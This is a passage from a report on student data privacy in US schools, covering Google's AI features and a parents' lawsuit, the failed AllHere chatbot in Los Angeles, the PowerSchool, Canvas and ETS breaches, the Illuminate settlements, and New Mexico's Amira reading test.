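Faisal (2026), in *Los Angeles Schools Quietly Switched Off Google's AI Overviews*, reported that the district called its suspension of AI Overviews temporary and gave no details of how it worked. The district may be hiding the summaries on its own laptops while Google's servers still generate them. If so, the block would not change what data Google receives, and Google could break it by changing the results page. KSL's *Los Angeles schools block Google's AI features, consider dropping tech giant's products* reports that some districts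 are considering leaving Google unless it gives them a permanent way to avoid the AI.

The district was not very transparent either. According to a local campaigner cited in PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026), it made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and students. Parents had complained that Google changed what their children saw without telling them, and now a district had done the same, though many parents liked the result.

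The critics' argument about Google's market power is also weak, because pupils can use another search engine at no cost and schools are already considering other providers. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged schools to turn off Google's AI and find alternatives to Search that better protect privacy. Buch thinks the chance that schools and students will avoid Google Search is "slim to none". Habit is strong, but changing a search engine is far easier than moving a whole district from Google Classroom to Microsoft, which has signed a teachers' union's privacy terms. Google's hold over schools may therefore be weakest in search, the product it has chosen to tie to AI. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told a school board committee that the district was not bound to Google's products, and the audience applauded.

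Google's best defence is that its November plan improves on the August one. "Today's announcements give schools more choice, not less," the company wrote on X. The plan does give schools more choice over Gemini, which pupils will now get only after a decision by their school, but it doesn't add an option for districts that want Search without AI.

### The parents' lawsuit

On the same day as the congressional letter, parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI subsidiary DeepMind in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are seeking an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, but no damages. They filed the case as a class action on behalf of American students and parents. Their claims are still only allegations, and a judge must approve the class before the parents can represent other families.

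Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the parents, lists privacy among seven kinds of harm but does not identify any particular data that Google allegedly collected or misused. The parents' privacy claim is therefore hard to judge from the press release, although Google's own description of the Search history settings gives families something specific to object to.

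The allegations about learning and health are more prominent. The parents allege that Google is "irreparably damaging the education and well-being" of young people, and that it knowingly supplied schools with defective products that cause psychological and physical harm. Common Sense Media's tests give these claims some outside support. The AI features in Search completed all 180 homework assignments the testers gave them. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm tested, including by missing signs of suicide risk. In a separate review in January, the school version of Gemini missed signs of psychosis and mania, and its Guided Learning mode was easy to leave.

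These results show that the products can do pupils' homework and respond badly to a child in distress. The parents would need other evidence to establish that pupils learned less or that anyone was hurt. The tests also came before the November changes. Google, by contrast, describes Guided Learning as "proven to drive positive learning outcomes" in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning*.

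*Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (Mion, 2026) reports that the parents also say Google in effect forces students to use its chatbot. This looks overstated as a claim against Google alone, because the August change did not override districts that had switched Gemini off, and from early 2027 no pupil should get Gemini unless a school turns it on. Google responded to the lawsuit by saying that it gives "schools and educators control over the technology in their classrooms" and would review the claims.

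That reply is a weaker answer to parents, because administrators control the settings. The November plan gives families in districts that have chosen Gemini no control of their own, although most parents in CDT's survey wanted to be able to opt their child out of AI tools. Meltzer reports that the Trump administration is considering making schools limit technology or allow parental opt-outs as a condition of federal internet subsidies.

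The order the parents want would go much further than an opt-out, because it would also take Gemini away from schools and families that have chosen it. A version of Search without AI answers would settle most of the dispute over tying and let New York and Los Angeles keep their bans without losing Google Search. It would not satisfy parents who object to any use of Gemini in schools.

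## The collapse of AllHere and the Los Angeles school chatbot

In March 2024, the Los Angeles Unified school district launched Ed, an AI chatbot supplied by AllHere, a Boston start-up with about 50 employees. Less than three months later, AllHere ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched Ed off. A former AllHere engineer said Ed had exposed pupils' personal information. Prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors.

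### What Los Angeles bought

Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016. Its main product sent text messages to families to reduce school absences. *Future of LAUSD's AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch* (Chapman, 2024) reported that the Los Angeles school board approved a contract with AllHere worth up to $6.2 million in June 2023. The contract was for two years, with three optional one-year renewals. By comparison, a district in Brownsville, Texas, had paid AllHere $49,390. Los Angeles had paid about $3 million by the time the company failed.

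Ed was partly a web portal that brought together a pupil's records, assignments, grades and mental health referrals behind a single login. Its chatbot was supposed to answer questions about this information and prompt pupils who were falling behind. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho told a conference that Ed would speak 100 languages and "fall in love with you". The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) reported that the chatbot answered only questions it recognised and might otherwise reply "Ask your teacher".

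*Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024), published by the education news site The 74, gives the most detailed account of the data. It reports that the contract connected Ed to Welligent, the software the district uses to track special education services, and called for Ed to "seamlessly integrate" with the district's central pupil database, which would supply attendance, grades, test results, demographics and parents' contact details. The district said there was no "direct integration" with that database because it processed the data internally before passing them on, but AllHere still received student data. In *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (Young, 2024), James Wiley, a market researcher who read the contract, said it did not mention some of the data the chatbot would need.

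It is unclear how many students used Ed. Carvalho said at the launch that 55,000 students in 101 schools would have it immediately. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) reports that the district later spoke of a small number of schools, each with a sample of students and parents.

### The engineer's account

Chris Whiteley was AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024. He told The 74 that Ed added students' personal information to every prompt it sent to the AI model, even when the question didn't require it. When someone typed only "Hello", Ed produced the student's grades and progress toward graduation. If a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, Ed processed data about all ten children, as Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges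 its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*.

Whiteley also said that Ed shared these prompts with other companies unnecessarily and that those companies logged the data. He said seven out of eight requests went to servers in other countries, including Japan, Sweden and Australia. Ed accessed its model through a Microsoft service that works with ChatGPT. If he is right, AllHere ignored data minimisation, the principle that software should use only the personal data a task requires. Thinkverse's tutor works without sending profile data, although Ed did need some records to answer questions about grades.

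Whiteley may have had a grudge, since he had lost his job and called his time at AllHere abusive, but he gave The 74 source code that showed Ed processing prompts on foreign servers. The code cannot show how many pupils' records passed through the system or whether anyone misused them. That June, hackers offered for sale Los Angeles pupils' data apparently taken from a supplier's storage with the cloud company Snowflake. The district said its investigation had found no link to AllHere or Ed.

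Whiteley says he warned the district, its inspector general and state officials before he went to the press, and that nobody replied. After The 74 published his account, the district said it took the concerns seriously and that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without written consent. Tony Aguilar, a district official, told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct Whiteley described would violate the contract.

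Whether AllHere broke its contract may depend on the wording. LAUSD's *Data Use Agreement*, a blank standard form for suppliers, forbids storing data abroad but does not mention processing it there. If the signed contract used the same wording, AllHere could have argued that a server in Sweden can process a prompt without storing it. That argument would fail for any prompts that companies abroad logged. The form also bars suppliers from disclosing student data to anyone else without a parent's consent. Read literally, this would rule out almost every chatbot that rents its model from another company, so the district probably does not enforce it.

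### What investigators found

The inspector general's staff interviewed Whiteley on 2 July 2024. Carvalho also promised a task force of outside experts, which he expected to finish in about three months. Keierleber and Moore reported that, as of March 2026, the district had shared no task force findings, and the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere. The Los Angeles public had paid $3 million and still had no official answer on whether Ed mishandled children's records. The district took 17 months to respond to The 74's request for contract records, and then asked whether the reporters still wanted them.

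In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, the office alleges that she told investors AllHere had earned $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and falsely claimed New York City's schools as a customer. Prosecutors say she obtained nearly $10 million and spent some of it on a house and her wedding. The identity theft charge appears to relate to a fake email account in the name of the company's financial consultant, not to pupils' identities.

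Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024. The court postponed conferences three times in 2025 so that the two sides could discuss a resolution, and the case file showed no activity between late September 2025 and March 2026. The case appears not to have reached a plea deal or trial by December 2026. A conviction would not establish what happened to the student data.

A second federal investigation became public on 25 February 2026, when the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. Winton and Blume's *FBI scrutiny of Superintendent Carvalho, LA Unified School District began with tip* quotes unnamed sources who say it began with a referral from the New York prosecutors. Agents also searched the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a friend of Carvalho's who says AllHere owes her $630,000 in commission for the Los Angeles deal. Kerr had called a meeting between AllHere and district staff five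 months before the board voted, although nobody has confirmed that it took place. Carvalho denies wrongdoing and says he had no part in choosing AllHere, which won the contract through competitive bidding. Authorities had not charged him with any crime when he resigned in June 2026, according to ABC7's *LAUSD Superintendent Alberto Carvalho resigns amid FBI investigation*.

### Who holds the data when a provider fails

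When AllHere shut down, the district still had its original records. Copies could have remained on AllHere's servers, on employees' computers and in the logs of the companies that processed Ed's prompts. The district said its data would keep the same protections "regardless of what happens to AllHere as a company". Those protections may still apply legally, but someone has to delete the files and close the accounts, and AllHere had only a very small team left.

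AllHere filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware on 13 August 2024, with liabilities of $1.75 million, according to *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (Russ, 2024). In Chapter 7, a court-appointed trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. One of the few assets that AllHere's remaining technology chief could name was a $500 laptop that Smith-Griffin had used. *Feds zero in on maker of LAUSD's failed AI chatbot* (Keierleber, 2024) reported that the company could not open the laptop because she had refused to give up the password. There is no evidence that it held student data, but nobody could have confirmed that it did not.

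A trustee can sell only what the company owns. Under the Los Angeles contract, which Young obtained, all project data remained "the exclusive property of LAUSD", so the trustee should have had no student data to sell. Where a contract has no such term, or where pupils sign up for a service themselves, a buyer may see the data as the company's most valuable remaining asset.

Under the US Bankruptcy Code, a company whose privacy policy forbids passing personal information to others cannot sell that information in bankruptcy unless the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed. But the rule covers information that consumers themselves supply to get a product for personal or household use, so it may not cover records that a school district uploads.

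### ConnectEDU's sale in 2014

The best-known test of these rules came a decade before AllHere's collapse. ConnectEDU, which helped students plan for college and careers, filed for bankruptcy in 2014 while holding data on about 20 million learners. Students had given the company their birth dates, addresses, phone numbers and interests, and schools had supplied other records under contract, according to THE Journal's *Beleaguered ConnectEDU Faces Data Decision in Bankruptcy Efforts* (2014). ConnectEDU's privacy policy promised users notice of any sale and a chance to remove their data first.

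The proposed sale provided for neither. In May 2014 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to let their staff write to the bankruptcy court. The letter, which was not an order, warned that the sale could violate both the Bankruptcy Code and the FTC Act, the law against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Education Week reported that the sale went ahead without ConnectEDU strictly following its policy. FunnyMonkey's blog post *Who Is Going To Be The Next ConnectEDU?* explains that the company had no employees left to carry out the FTC's recommendations, and that most people heard about the sale only afterwards. Neither ConnectEDU's clear promise nor the FTC's attempt to hold the company to it helped much once the staff had gone.

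Old records also cost money to keep, and sometimes nobody wants to pay. After the college chain Corinthian Colleges went bankrupt, the CCI Student Creditors Trust (2016) asked the court to set procedures for the "retention, abandonment, or disposal" of student records. Abandonment could be worse than a sale for a former student who needs proof of a qualification.

### What a contract needs to say

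AllHere had to delete a student's information "upon request of the district", so the district had to make the request while the company still had someone to act on it. The district's standard form is better because it requires a supplier to return or destroy personal data within 60 days of no longer needing them, and to certify any destruction. It also forbids the supplier to transfer access to another institution, which should stop a buyer from taking over the data. But the penalty for failing to return or destroy the data is a ban of at least five years on receiving more, which would not deter a company that is closing.

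A stronger contract would require deletion when the service stops, without waiting for a request. Tying the duty to bankruptcy is riskier, because American courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that end a contract just because one side has gone bankrupt. The duty should cover backups, logs and every subprocessor, because deleting AllHere's own copy would not have removed a prompt from another company's log. The provider should return anything the school lacks, such as chat histories, before deleting it, and keep whatever investigators need. Deletion terms in the 2026 teachers' union standard serve the same purpose, but such terms work only if someone carries them out. A district can at least cut off the provider's access to its databases on the day the service ends, and doesn't need the provider's cooperation to do so.

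### Start-ups and large companies

AllHere had far less money than Google or Microsoft to survive a bad year or fix a bad design. Michael Feldstein, an education technology consultant, guessed that connecting Ed to nearly all of the district's important systems could cost ten times what AllHere was being paid. The company had little experience of such work, and Whiteley said its senior executives "didn't understand how to protect data". A large provider has specialist security teams and usually runs more of its own servers, whereas a start-up has to configure services it rents. If Ed did send prompts abroad, the fault may well have been in how AllHere set up Microsoft's service. Large companies are vulnerable too, as the theft of data stored with Snowflake showed.

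The district had much more bargaining power over AllHere than it has over Google. It owned the chatbot and was due a 2% royalty if other districts used it. But a former AllHere executive told Chapman that staff were unable "to say no or to slow things down", and that the company rushed the launch. Such pressure may lead a supplier to agree to privacy terms with its biggest customer that it cannot keep.

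Aguilar said the district did not suspect trouble until the day of the furloughs, and if the charges are true, AllHere's own investors were deceived for years. Better checks beforehand might still have helped. A call to New York City's schools could have exposed the false customer claim that prosecutors allege. A technical test of what Ed sent along with the word "Hello" would have been more useful for privacy, and would not have depended on the company's accounts.

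Rob Nelson of the University of Pennsylvania suggested putting $10,000 into each of five teacher-led projects instead of spending millions of dollars on one project. This would limit the financial loss if a start-up failed. But five small companies could then hold student data instead of one, unless the trials used invented records.

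## The PowerSchool and Canvas data breaches

The worries about AllHere centred on one district, but PowerSchool and Instructure each serve thousands of schools. PowerSchool sells student information systems, the databases that hold a school's official records on its pupils, and Instructure owns the learning management system Canvas. Attackers stole student data from PowerSchool in December 2024 and from Instructure in spring 2026. Later in 2026, an intruder copied the records of millions of Californian pupils from the contractor that runs the state's tests.

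### PowerSchool

The PowerSchool attacker used a contractor's username and password to enter the company's customer support portal. From there he used a maintenance tool meant for support engineers to reach schools' databases and copy whole tables of pupil and teacher data. Wisconsin DATCP's *Data Breaches* (2026), the state consumer agency's public list, dates the theft to between 19 and 28 December 2024. The stolen data covered current and former pupils, parents and teachers, and included names, contact details, birth dates, Social Security numbers and some medical alerts. The information exposed about each family depended on what its district had entered.

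PowerSchool paid a ransom and accepted a video as evidence that the hacker had deleted the data. A few months later, in May 2025, extortionists began using the same data to threaten individual school districts in the United States and Canada, and the company publicly confirmed the payment.

Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts charged Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student. Their court papers do not name PowerSchool, but the details match, including a demand for about $2.85 million in bitcoin and a threat to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Lane pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. The 60 million figure comes from an extortion threat, so it may be exaggerated. Wisconsin DATCP still lists the total as unknown.

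Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, alleging that it had neglected basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This second check would probably have made the stolen password much less useful.

### Canvas

The Canvas attackers got in through Free for Teacher, a version of Canvas that teachers could use without their school buying it. In its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), Instructure blamed a flaw in how that version handled support tickets. According to Campus Alert Archive, an unofficial collection of documents on the incident, the free accounts ran on the same system as the paid ones, but nobody checked that a new user belonged to a school. The archive dates the first intrusion to 25 April 2026.

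Instructure detected the intruders on 29 April and revoked their access. On the evening of 6 May, it marked the incident as resolved, according to Pingoru's *Instructure incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices. The attackers returned the next day through a second flaw and put a ransom message on the login pages of about 330 institutions. Instructure took Canvas offline during exam season and had it fully working again by 9 May.

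The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which demanded a briefing from Instructure, the group wrote that it had attacked again because the company had ignored its messages and patched the software instead of negotiating. The second attack was more visible but may have done less harm to privacy. CrowdStrike, the security firm investigating for Instructure, found no evidence that the attackers took more data on 7 May.

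Instructure said the attackers took usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. It found no evidence that they had taken passwords, birth dates, government identifiers or financial information. If this is correct, the Canvas data are less useful for identity theft than the PowerSchool data.

The messages could still be very personal. *Canvas Security Incident*, a notice to families from the Chaffey school district in California, warned that they could contain anything users had typed. Instructure's chief executive, Steve Daly, assured customers that "core learning data", such as coursework, was safe, but many parents would worry more about a stranger reading their child's message to a teacher about being bullied than reading the child's homework.

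On 11 May, Instructure announced an "agreement with the unauthorized actor". It said the attackers had returned the data, supplied digital records of its destruction and promised not to extort any customers, but it did not mention money. The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation* and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) both describe the agreement as a ransom payment. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, said only that the deal suggested a ransom was likely paid (Deseret News, 2026).

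A log can show that someone deleted one copy of a file, but it can't rule out other copies. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet*, written for schools to pass on, concedes that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals. Paying might still have been sensible if it lowered the chance of immediate publication. But PowerSchool's customers had already learned that criminals' promises to delete data can be unreliable, and each payment gives criminals a reason to attack another school supplier.

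### How many people the Canvas breach affected

The usual figure for the Canvas breach, 275 million people, comes from the attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported it on 7 May from the ransom message, which threatened to leak data from that many students and staff at nearly 9,000 institutions. Wisconsin DATCP, a state agency, then repeated the attackers' figure in its listing of the breach, as "reportedly 275 million users", and gave the number of Wisconsin residents affected as unknown.

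Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects breach notices from state and federal agencies, uses the largest count reported for each breach. It therefore included the 275 million figure in its total of 343 million for all American breaches in the first half of 2026, but warned that nobody had independently verified that figure. The total counts people once for each breach that exposed their data, so a teenager affected by both the Canvas breach and a hospital breach would count twice.

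Education had more people affected than any other sector, at 279.5 million, if the 275 million figure is included. The sector's other breaches affected about 4.5 million people, fewer than in health care, finance or government.

Instructure has more than 30 million active users, about a ninth of the attackers' figure. Both numbers could be accurate, because the attackers may have included former students and dormant accounts, and counted people with accounts at several institutions more than once. The attackers also had reason to exaggerate. Instructure had not published its own total by August.

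Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found fifteen public filings on the breach, from four states. Only two gave a count that didn't rely on the attackers, and together they cover about 18,400 people. Massachusetts is the only one of the four states that requires companies to report how many residents a breach affected. The true total is almost certainly far above 18,400 and may be well below 275 million.

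The number of institutions that lost data is also uncertain. In *Canvas Update, May 27, 2026*, two senior officials at San José State University told staff and students that, according to Instructure, the university's data had not left Canvas (Del Casino and Wessells, 2026). The attack had still disrupted the campus, so counting disrupted institutions would overstate how many lost data.

### Limited losses in Britain

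British evidence suggests that the Canvas breach did modest financial damage. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a UK body that grades cyberattacks by their economic effects, found that it affected about 160 higher education institutions. CIR Magazine's *Canvas cyber incident prompts HE resilience warning* breaks them down into about 70 universities, 50 colleges and 40 specialist schools, although some headlines called them all universities. The attackers obtained messages in only a limited number of cases.

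The incident fell below the centre's lowest category, which starts at losses of £10 million or more than 0.01% of UK organisations affected. Maundrill (2026) reports in *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas* that most of the cost came from responding to the breach rather than from long interruptions. The centre also found no evidence that the attackers had moved from Canvas into the institutions' other systems.

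These findings are reassuring about institutions' budgets but less informative about students, because the scale does not measure the harm of a stranger reading someone's messages. The centre expects criminals to use the data for convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. An email that names a pupil's course and teacher would fool more people than a generic one, and the losses might never be included in any estimate of the Canvas breach's cost.

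### The theft of California's test records

Educational Testing Service (ETS), a nonprofit, runs California's standardised school tests. IntelFusions' *Hackers stole data on millions of California students* (2026) reports that between 22 May and 18 September 2026, an intruder with a compromised login copied files from a server ETS used for bulk transfers. The data cover everyone enrolled in the state's public schools since 2023, and may include home addresses, disabilities, countries of origin and test results. The state said the thief did not get Social Security numbers or parents' information. By 20 October, no group had claimed the theft, and ETS had found no sign that anyone had published the data. The state's education department said ETS had reduced the risk of publication but would not explain how, according to Greig's *California warns all public school students of data stolen in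 contractor breach* (2026).

### The role of AI

AI features had no known role in any of these three breaches. The PowerSchool and ETS intruders used other people's logins, and the first Canvas intrusion exploited a flaw in support tickets. Instructure's account of the breach mentions no AI feature, and its list of stolen data does not include chatbot conversations. These cases are therefore not evidence that adding a chatbot makes a school platform easier to break into.

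The PowerSchool and Canvas breaches do show that anything a platform stores can be stolen. A tutoring app's chat log is much like a Canvas inbox, since a child can type anything into either. If the girl with the *Macbeth* essay had told her teacher about her mother's illness in a Canvas message, the thieves might have a copy.

### Why one failure reaches thousands of schools

Canvas is software as a service, meaning that Instructure runs one system on servers it rents and gives each school a separate area within it. Only software separates these areas, so a flaw in the shared system can expose many schools at once. Cal OES's *ShinyHunters Compromise of Canvas LMS*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office, calls this a "one-to-many attack". In the 1990s, a thief would have had to break into each school separately to get its records. With Canvas, even schools that had never used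 a free account were exposed to the flaw in Free for Teacher.

PowerSchool's support tool was the link between schools. It could reach even databases that districts kept on their own servers, if the district had left remote access on. In November 2025, Ontario's and Alberta's privacy commissioners criticised school bodies for not limiting the company's access to the times when they needed support. Some schools could therefore have protected themselves if they had known that remote access was on.

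Shared platforms also connect to other systems. After the Canvas breach, Chaffey temporarily stopped data flowing between Canvas and its student information system. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Education Department, passed on Instructure's advice to replace the digital keys that link Canvas to other software. The department also urged schools to use multi-factor authentication everywhere. This helps protect against stolen passwords, but it might not have stopped the Canvas attackers, who started from accounts that almost anyone could open.

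Storing the data in thousands of small systems would not necessarily be safer, because few districts can afford a security team and criminals regularly break into districts' own servers. A shared provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Shared platforms probably lead to fewer but much larger breaches, and they give extortionists a target that can afford to pay.

### How families found out

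Parents usually hear about a breach from the school, which hears about it from the provider. Shumaker, an American law firm, counts roughly 130 state student privacy statutes and says most privacy rules for schools require the school, rather than the provider, to notify people. Schools therefore often have to explain a breach they know less about than the provider does. A school may also have to inform the state's attorney general and the credit agencies, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The Instructure Canvas incident*.

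| Breach | Intruder's access | Discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool | 19–28 December 2024 | 28 December | Schools told on 7 January 2025 |
| Canvas | From 25 April 2026 | 29 April | Public statement on 1 May; affected institutions told on 5 May |
| ETS | 22 May–18 September 2026 | 25 September | Notices to families began on 16 October |

Schools do not always learn much from a breach notice. Michael Nate, the superintendent in Reedsville, Wisconsin, told the public radio network WPR that PowerSchool seemed to have sent every customer the same email. He still did not know whether his district was fully affected. Chaffey told families that its notice reflected only what Instructure had shared so far. Four weeks after Instructure detected the attack, San José State announced that its data were safe.

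Instructure published its full account on 8 May, according to On EdTech's *Instructure is risking the trust that built Canvas*. By then, many pupils had seen the attackers' explanation on their login page. Daly apologised for the silence and said the company had wanted to get the facts right before speaking. That concern is fair because early accounts of a breach are often wrong, but a provider can tell schools that an intruder got in, and which systems are involved, before it knows how many records are missing. The teachers' union contract terms of 2026 set a 72-hour limit for notice. PowerSchool took ten days and Instructure took six, so both would have missed that limit if it ran from discovery.

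Much of the technical evidence remains private. Internet2, a technology consortium for American universities, offered CrowdStrike's interim findings to member institutions that subscribe to Canvas through it, but did not release them publicly. Parents had no comparable access. No federal agency clearly took charge, though the Education Department asked Instructure for information to check compliance with FERPA. Michael Klein of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, coordinated state leaders' response and later said he felt like "one person holding together a sector" (*Between a Breach and a Hard Place*, Institute for Security and Technology).

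### How retention multiplies the harm

According to Greig, the ETS theft also affected students who had left a Californian school as far back as 2006 without the state confirming that they had transferred to another. The state may have good reasons to track these students, but it is much less clear why a testing contractor needed their records on a file transfer server. In Toronto, the school board said that the data stolen through PowerSchool went back to 1985.

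To see how much difference a time limit makes, suppose a district has 13,000 pupils, 1,000 in each of 13 grades. Each year 1,000 leave and 1,000 start, and nobody else joins or leaves. The provider creates one file per pupil per year, containing that year's messages, marks and AI chats. A thief copies everything at the end of a school year.

The thief gets 13,000 files if the provider keeps them for one year and 130,000 if it keeps them for ten. Those 130,000 files concern 22,000 people, counting the 13,000 current pupils and the 1,000 who left in each of the previous nine years.

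| What the thief gets | One-year retention | Ten-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Annual files | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| People | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| Average files per person | 1 | 5.9 |

Longer retention therefore exposes about 70% more people and nearly six times as much data about each person. For a pupil finishing twelfth grade, a breach would expose records going back to third grade. For a provider with 1,000 such districts, longer retention would raise the number of exposed files from 13 million to 130 million. Real districts have more pupils moving in and out, which would further increase the number of people affected.

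Schools cannot delete everything after a year, because former pupils need transcripts. But a transcript is one page, and universities will not ask for an applicant's childhood chats with an AI maths tutor. Khan Academy's 365-day limit on Khanmigo chats is close to what the first column shows, whereas MagicSchool sets no fixed limit while a school remains a customer.

### What authorities ordered Illuminate Education to do

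In late December 2021, a hacker got into the databases of Illuminate Education, an American company whose software tracks pupils' grades, attendance and progress. The hacker used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. The FTC put the number of students affected at 10.1 million, and the data included birth dates, school records and health information. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had stored student data without encryption and had taken nearly two years to tell some school districts about the breach. Those districts had more than 380,000 students in total.

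In November 2025, California, New York and Connecticut announced settlements totalling $5.1 million, with $3.25 million going to California, $1.7 million to New York and $150,000 to Connecticut. New York counted about 1.7 million affected students, so its share was roughly a dollar per student, and the money went to the state. The company also agreed to improve its security.

The FTC announced its own settlement in December 2025. It included no fine, because the agency generally cannot impose one for a first violation of the FTC Act. COPPA allows penalties and has its own security and retention duties, but the FTC did not base this case on it. The proposed order would require Illuminate to run a proper security programme, delete personal data it does not need, and publish a schedule explaining why it keeps each kind of data and when it will delete it. Illuminate would also have to tell the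 FTC about any future breach that it reports to another authority.

The settlements came almost four years after the breach, by which time a student who had been in ninth grade when it happened had finished high school. The deletion requirement may still protect students more than the $5.1 million does, because it reduces the data a future attacker could steal. The public schedule would also give parents a date by which the company should have deleted their children's data. PowerSchool's and Instructure's customers had no such date when those companies were breached.

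## AI scoring of pupils' work and the right to an explanation

Software can harm a pupil by drawing the wrong conclusion from her data, even if the data are never stolen. A low reading score may put a six-year-old in a slower group or lead to tests for dyslexia, and her parents will want to know how the software produced it. New Mexico requires schools to use a program that listens to young children read. In Massachusetts, software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the 2025 state tests.

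### What New Mexico's reading test records

Amira Learning, a San Francisco company, makes the New Mexico program, Amira. The state's public schools have had to use it in kindergarten through second grade since the start of the 2025–26 school year (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). Pupils take the test three times a year in sessions of about 20 minutes, according to Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP*.

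New Mexico more or less inherited the program. Its schools had been using a test from Istation, which Amira Learning acquired in 2024, according to an Albuquerque Journal report in KUNM's *THURS* (2026). The state pays $2.7 million a year for Amira, including $1.4 million for the statewide assessment. In May 2026, an analyst for the legislature's education committee said it was unclear how the state had vetted the program.

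Under Amira Learning's *Privacy Policy* (20 July 2026), the school supplies each pupil's name, school email address, class and grade. The software then records the child's voice, which stories they read and where they tap. In its technical guide for 2025–26, the company also listed keystrokes and eye-tracking among the data it analyses. Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* for 2026–27 has nearly the same sentence but omits eye-tracking. The company may have stopped tracking eyes or only stopped mentioning it.

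Many parents call the recordings biometric data. The company replies that it never makes a voiceprint, a mathematical profile that can identify a speaker. The distinction is fair, but someone who stole a recording could make a voiceprint from it.

### How the program makes a score

Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide* describes the scoring in some detail. In the main task, the child reads a passage aloud for between 90 seconds and four minutes. The software times each word, marks it right or wrong, and calculates how many words the child read correctly per minute.

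Other tasks test letters, sounds, made-up words and vocabulary. For most of these, the program uses a standard statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the child's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong readers from weak ones. A child whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1 and the child's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The program starts from the typical ability for the child's grade and adjusts its estimate after seeing the answers, so on a short test, estimates for children with unusually high or low ability are pulled towards the average.

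The program combines this estimate with words correct per minute and with how quickly the child names familiar things, such as colours, to produce a single score on a scale of school grades. A child who scores 1.1 at the start of third grade is two grades behind. The company chose the weights by checking which measures best predicted end-of-year results, but its chapter on scoring does not list the weights. The program also keeps updating the score from practice sessions, so a parent who had every answer from one test still could not recalculate it.

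### The districts' objections

On 30 July 2026, the Santa Fe district announced that it would stop using Amira until the state gave guidance on privacy. Los Alamos followed within days. Its superintendent, Jennifer Guy, wrote that the district could not fully answer families' questions about where the company stored the recordings, how long it kept them and who could hear them. She also raised concerns about accuracy and moved pupils to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives in person.

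The state responded on 4 August with a memo that let districts use a paper test or apply for a waiver to use another assessment, according to Jones of the Albuquerque newspaper The Paper. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reports that 18 districts and charter schools had chosen alternatives by 1 September. The state also let districts choose when the company deletes recordings, or have it save none.

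Albuquerque, the largest district, kept the program after parents presented nearly 800 signatures against it. The district had gone further than the state required by recording third graders and four-year-olds every week. The company certified that it had deleted the district's older recordings. It now deletes test recordings within 48 hours and no longer records tutoring sessions, although it still scores them. In *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future*, Willis (2026) reports a similar deletion in Las Cruces, where board members and parents also questioned the test's reliability.

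Parents particularly objected to Amira Learning using children's voices to train its models, and the company has described this practice in several ways. *Statement on the Security of Student Data AI* says the company trains on a subset of anonymised pupil recordings, chosen to cover different accents, ages and reading levels. *Amira Data Privacy*, a sheet for parents on the Idaho education department's website, says voice data are "used only to support instruction". The July policy allows the company to use recordings to improve its AI models. Yet in August its chief executive, Mark Angel, complained that people wrongly thought it kept the audio for "some interior purpose".

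Amira Learning's *Privacy & Security* now states that the company trains models only on de-identified data and does not use recordings "directly" for training, but it does not define "directly". A district can opt out of model improvement, but that setting is separate from the one for audio retention. A district that told the company to keep no recordings could easily believe it had also opted out of training.

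The state's education department defended the test by pointing out that it is not a chatbot or a large language model. This addresses a fear that some parents probably had, but speech recognition also relies on machine learning and can be hard to explain. Anthropic's *Amira helps millions of students master reading* describes Amira Learning as a user of Claude models and mentions "comprehension conversations" with pupils. That need not contradict the department's statement, which was only about the test, and Amira Learning's *Amira's Privacy Commitement* says that student data never enter Claude. But parents who read all three statements would struggle to tell which kind of AI their child was using.

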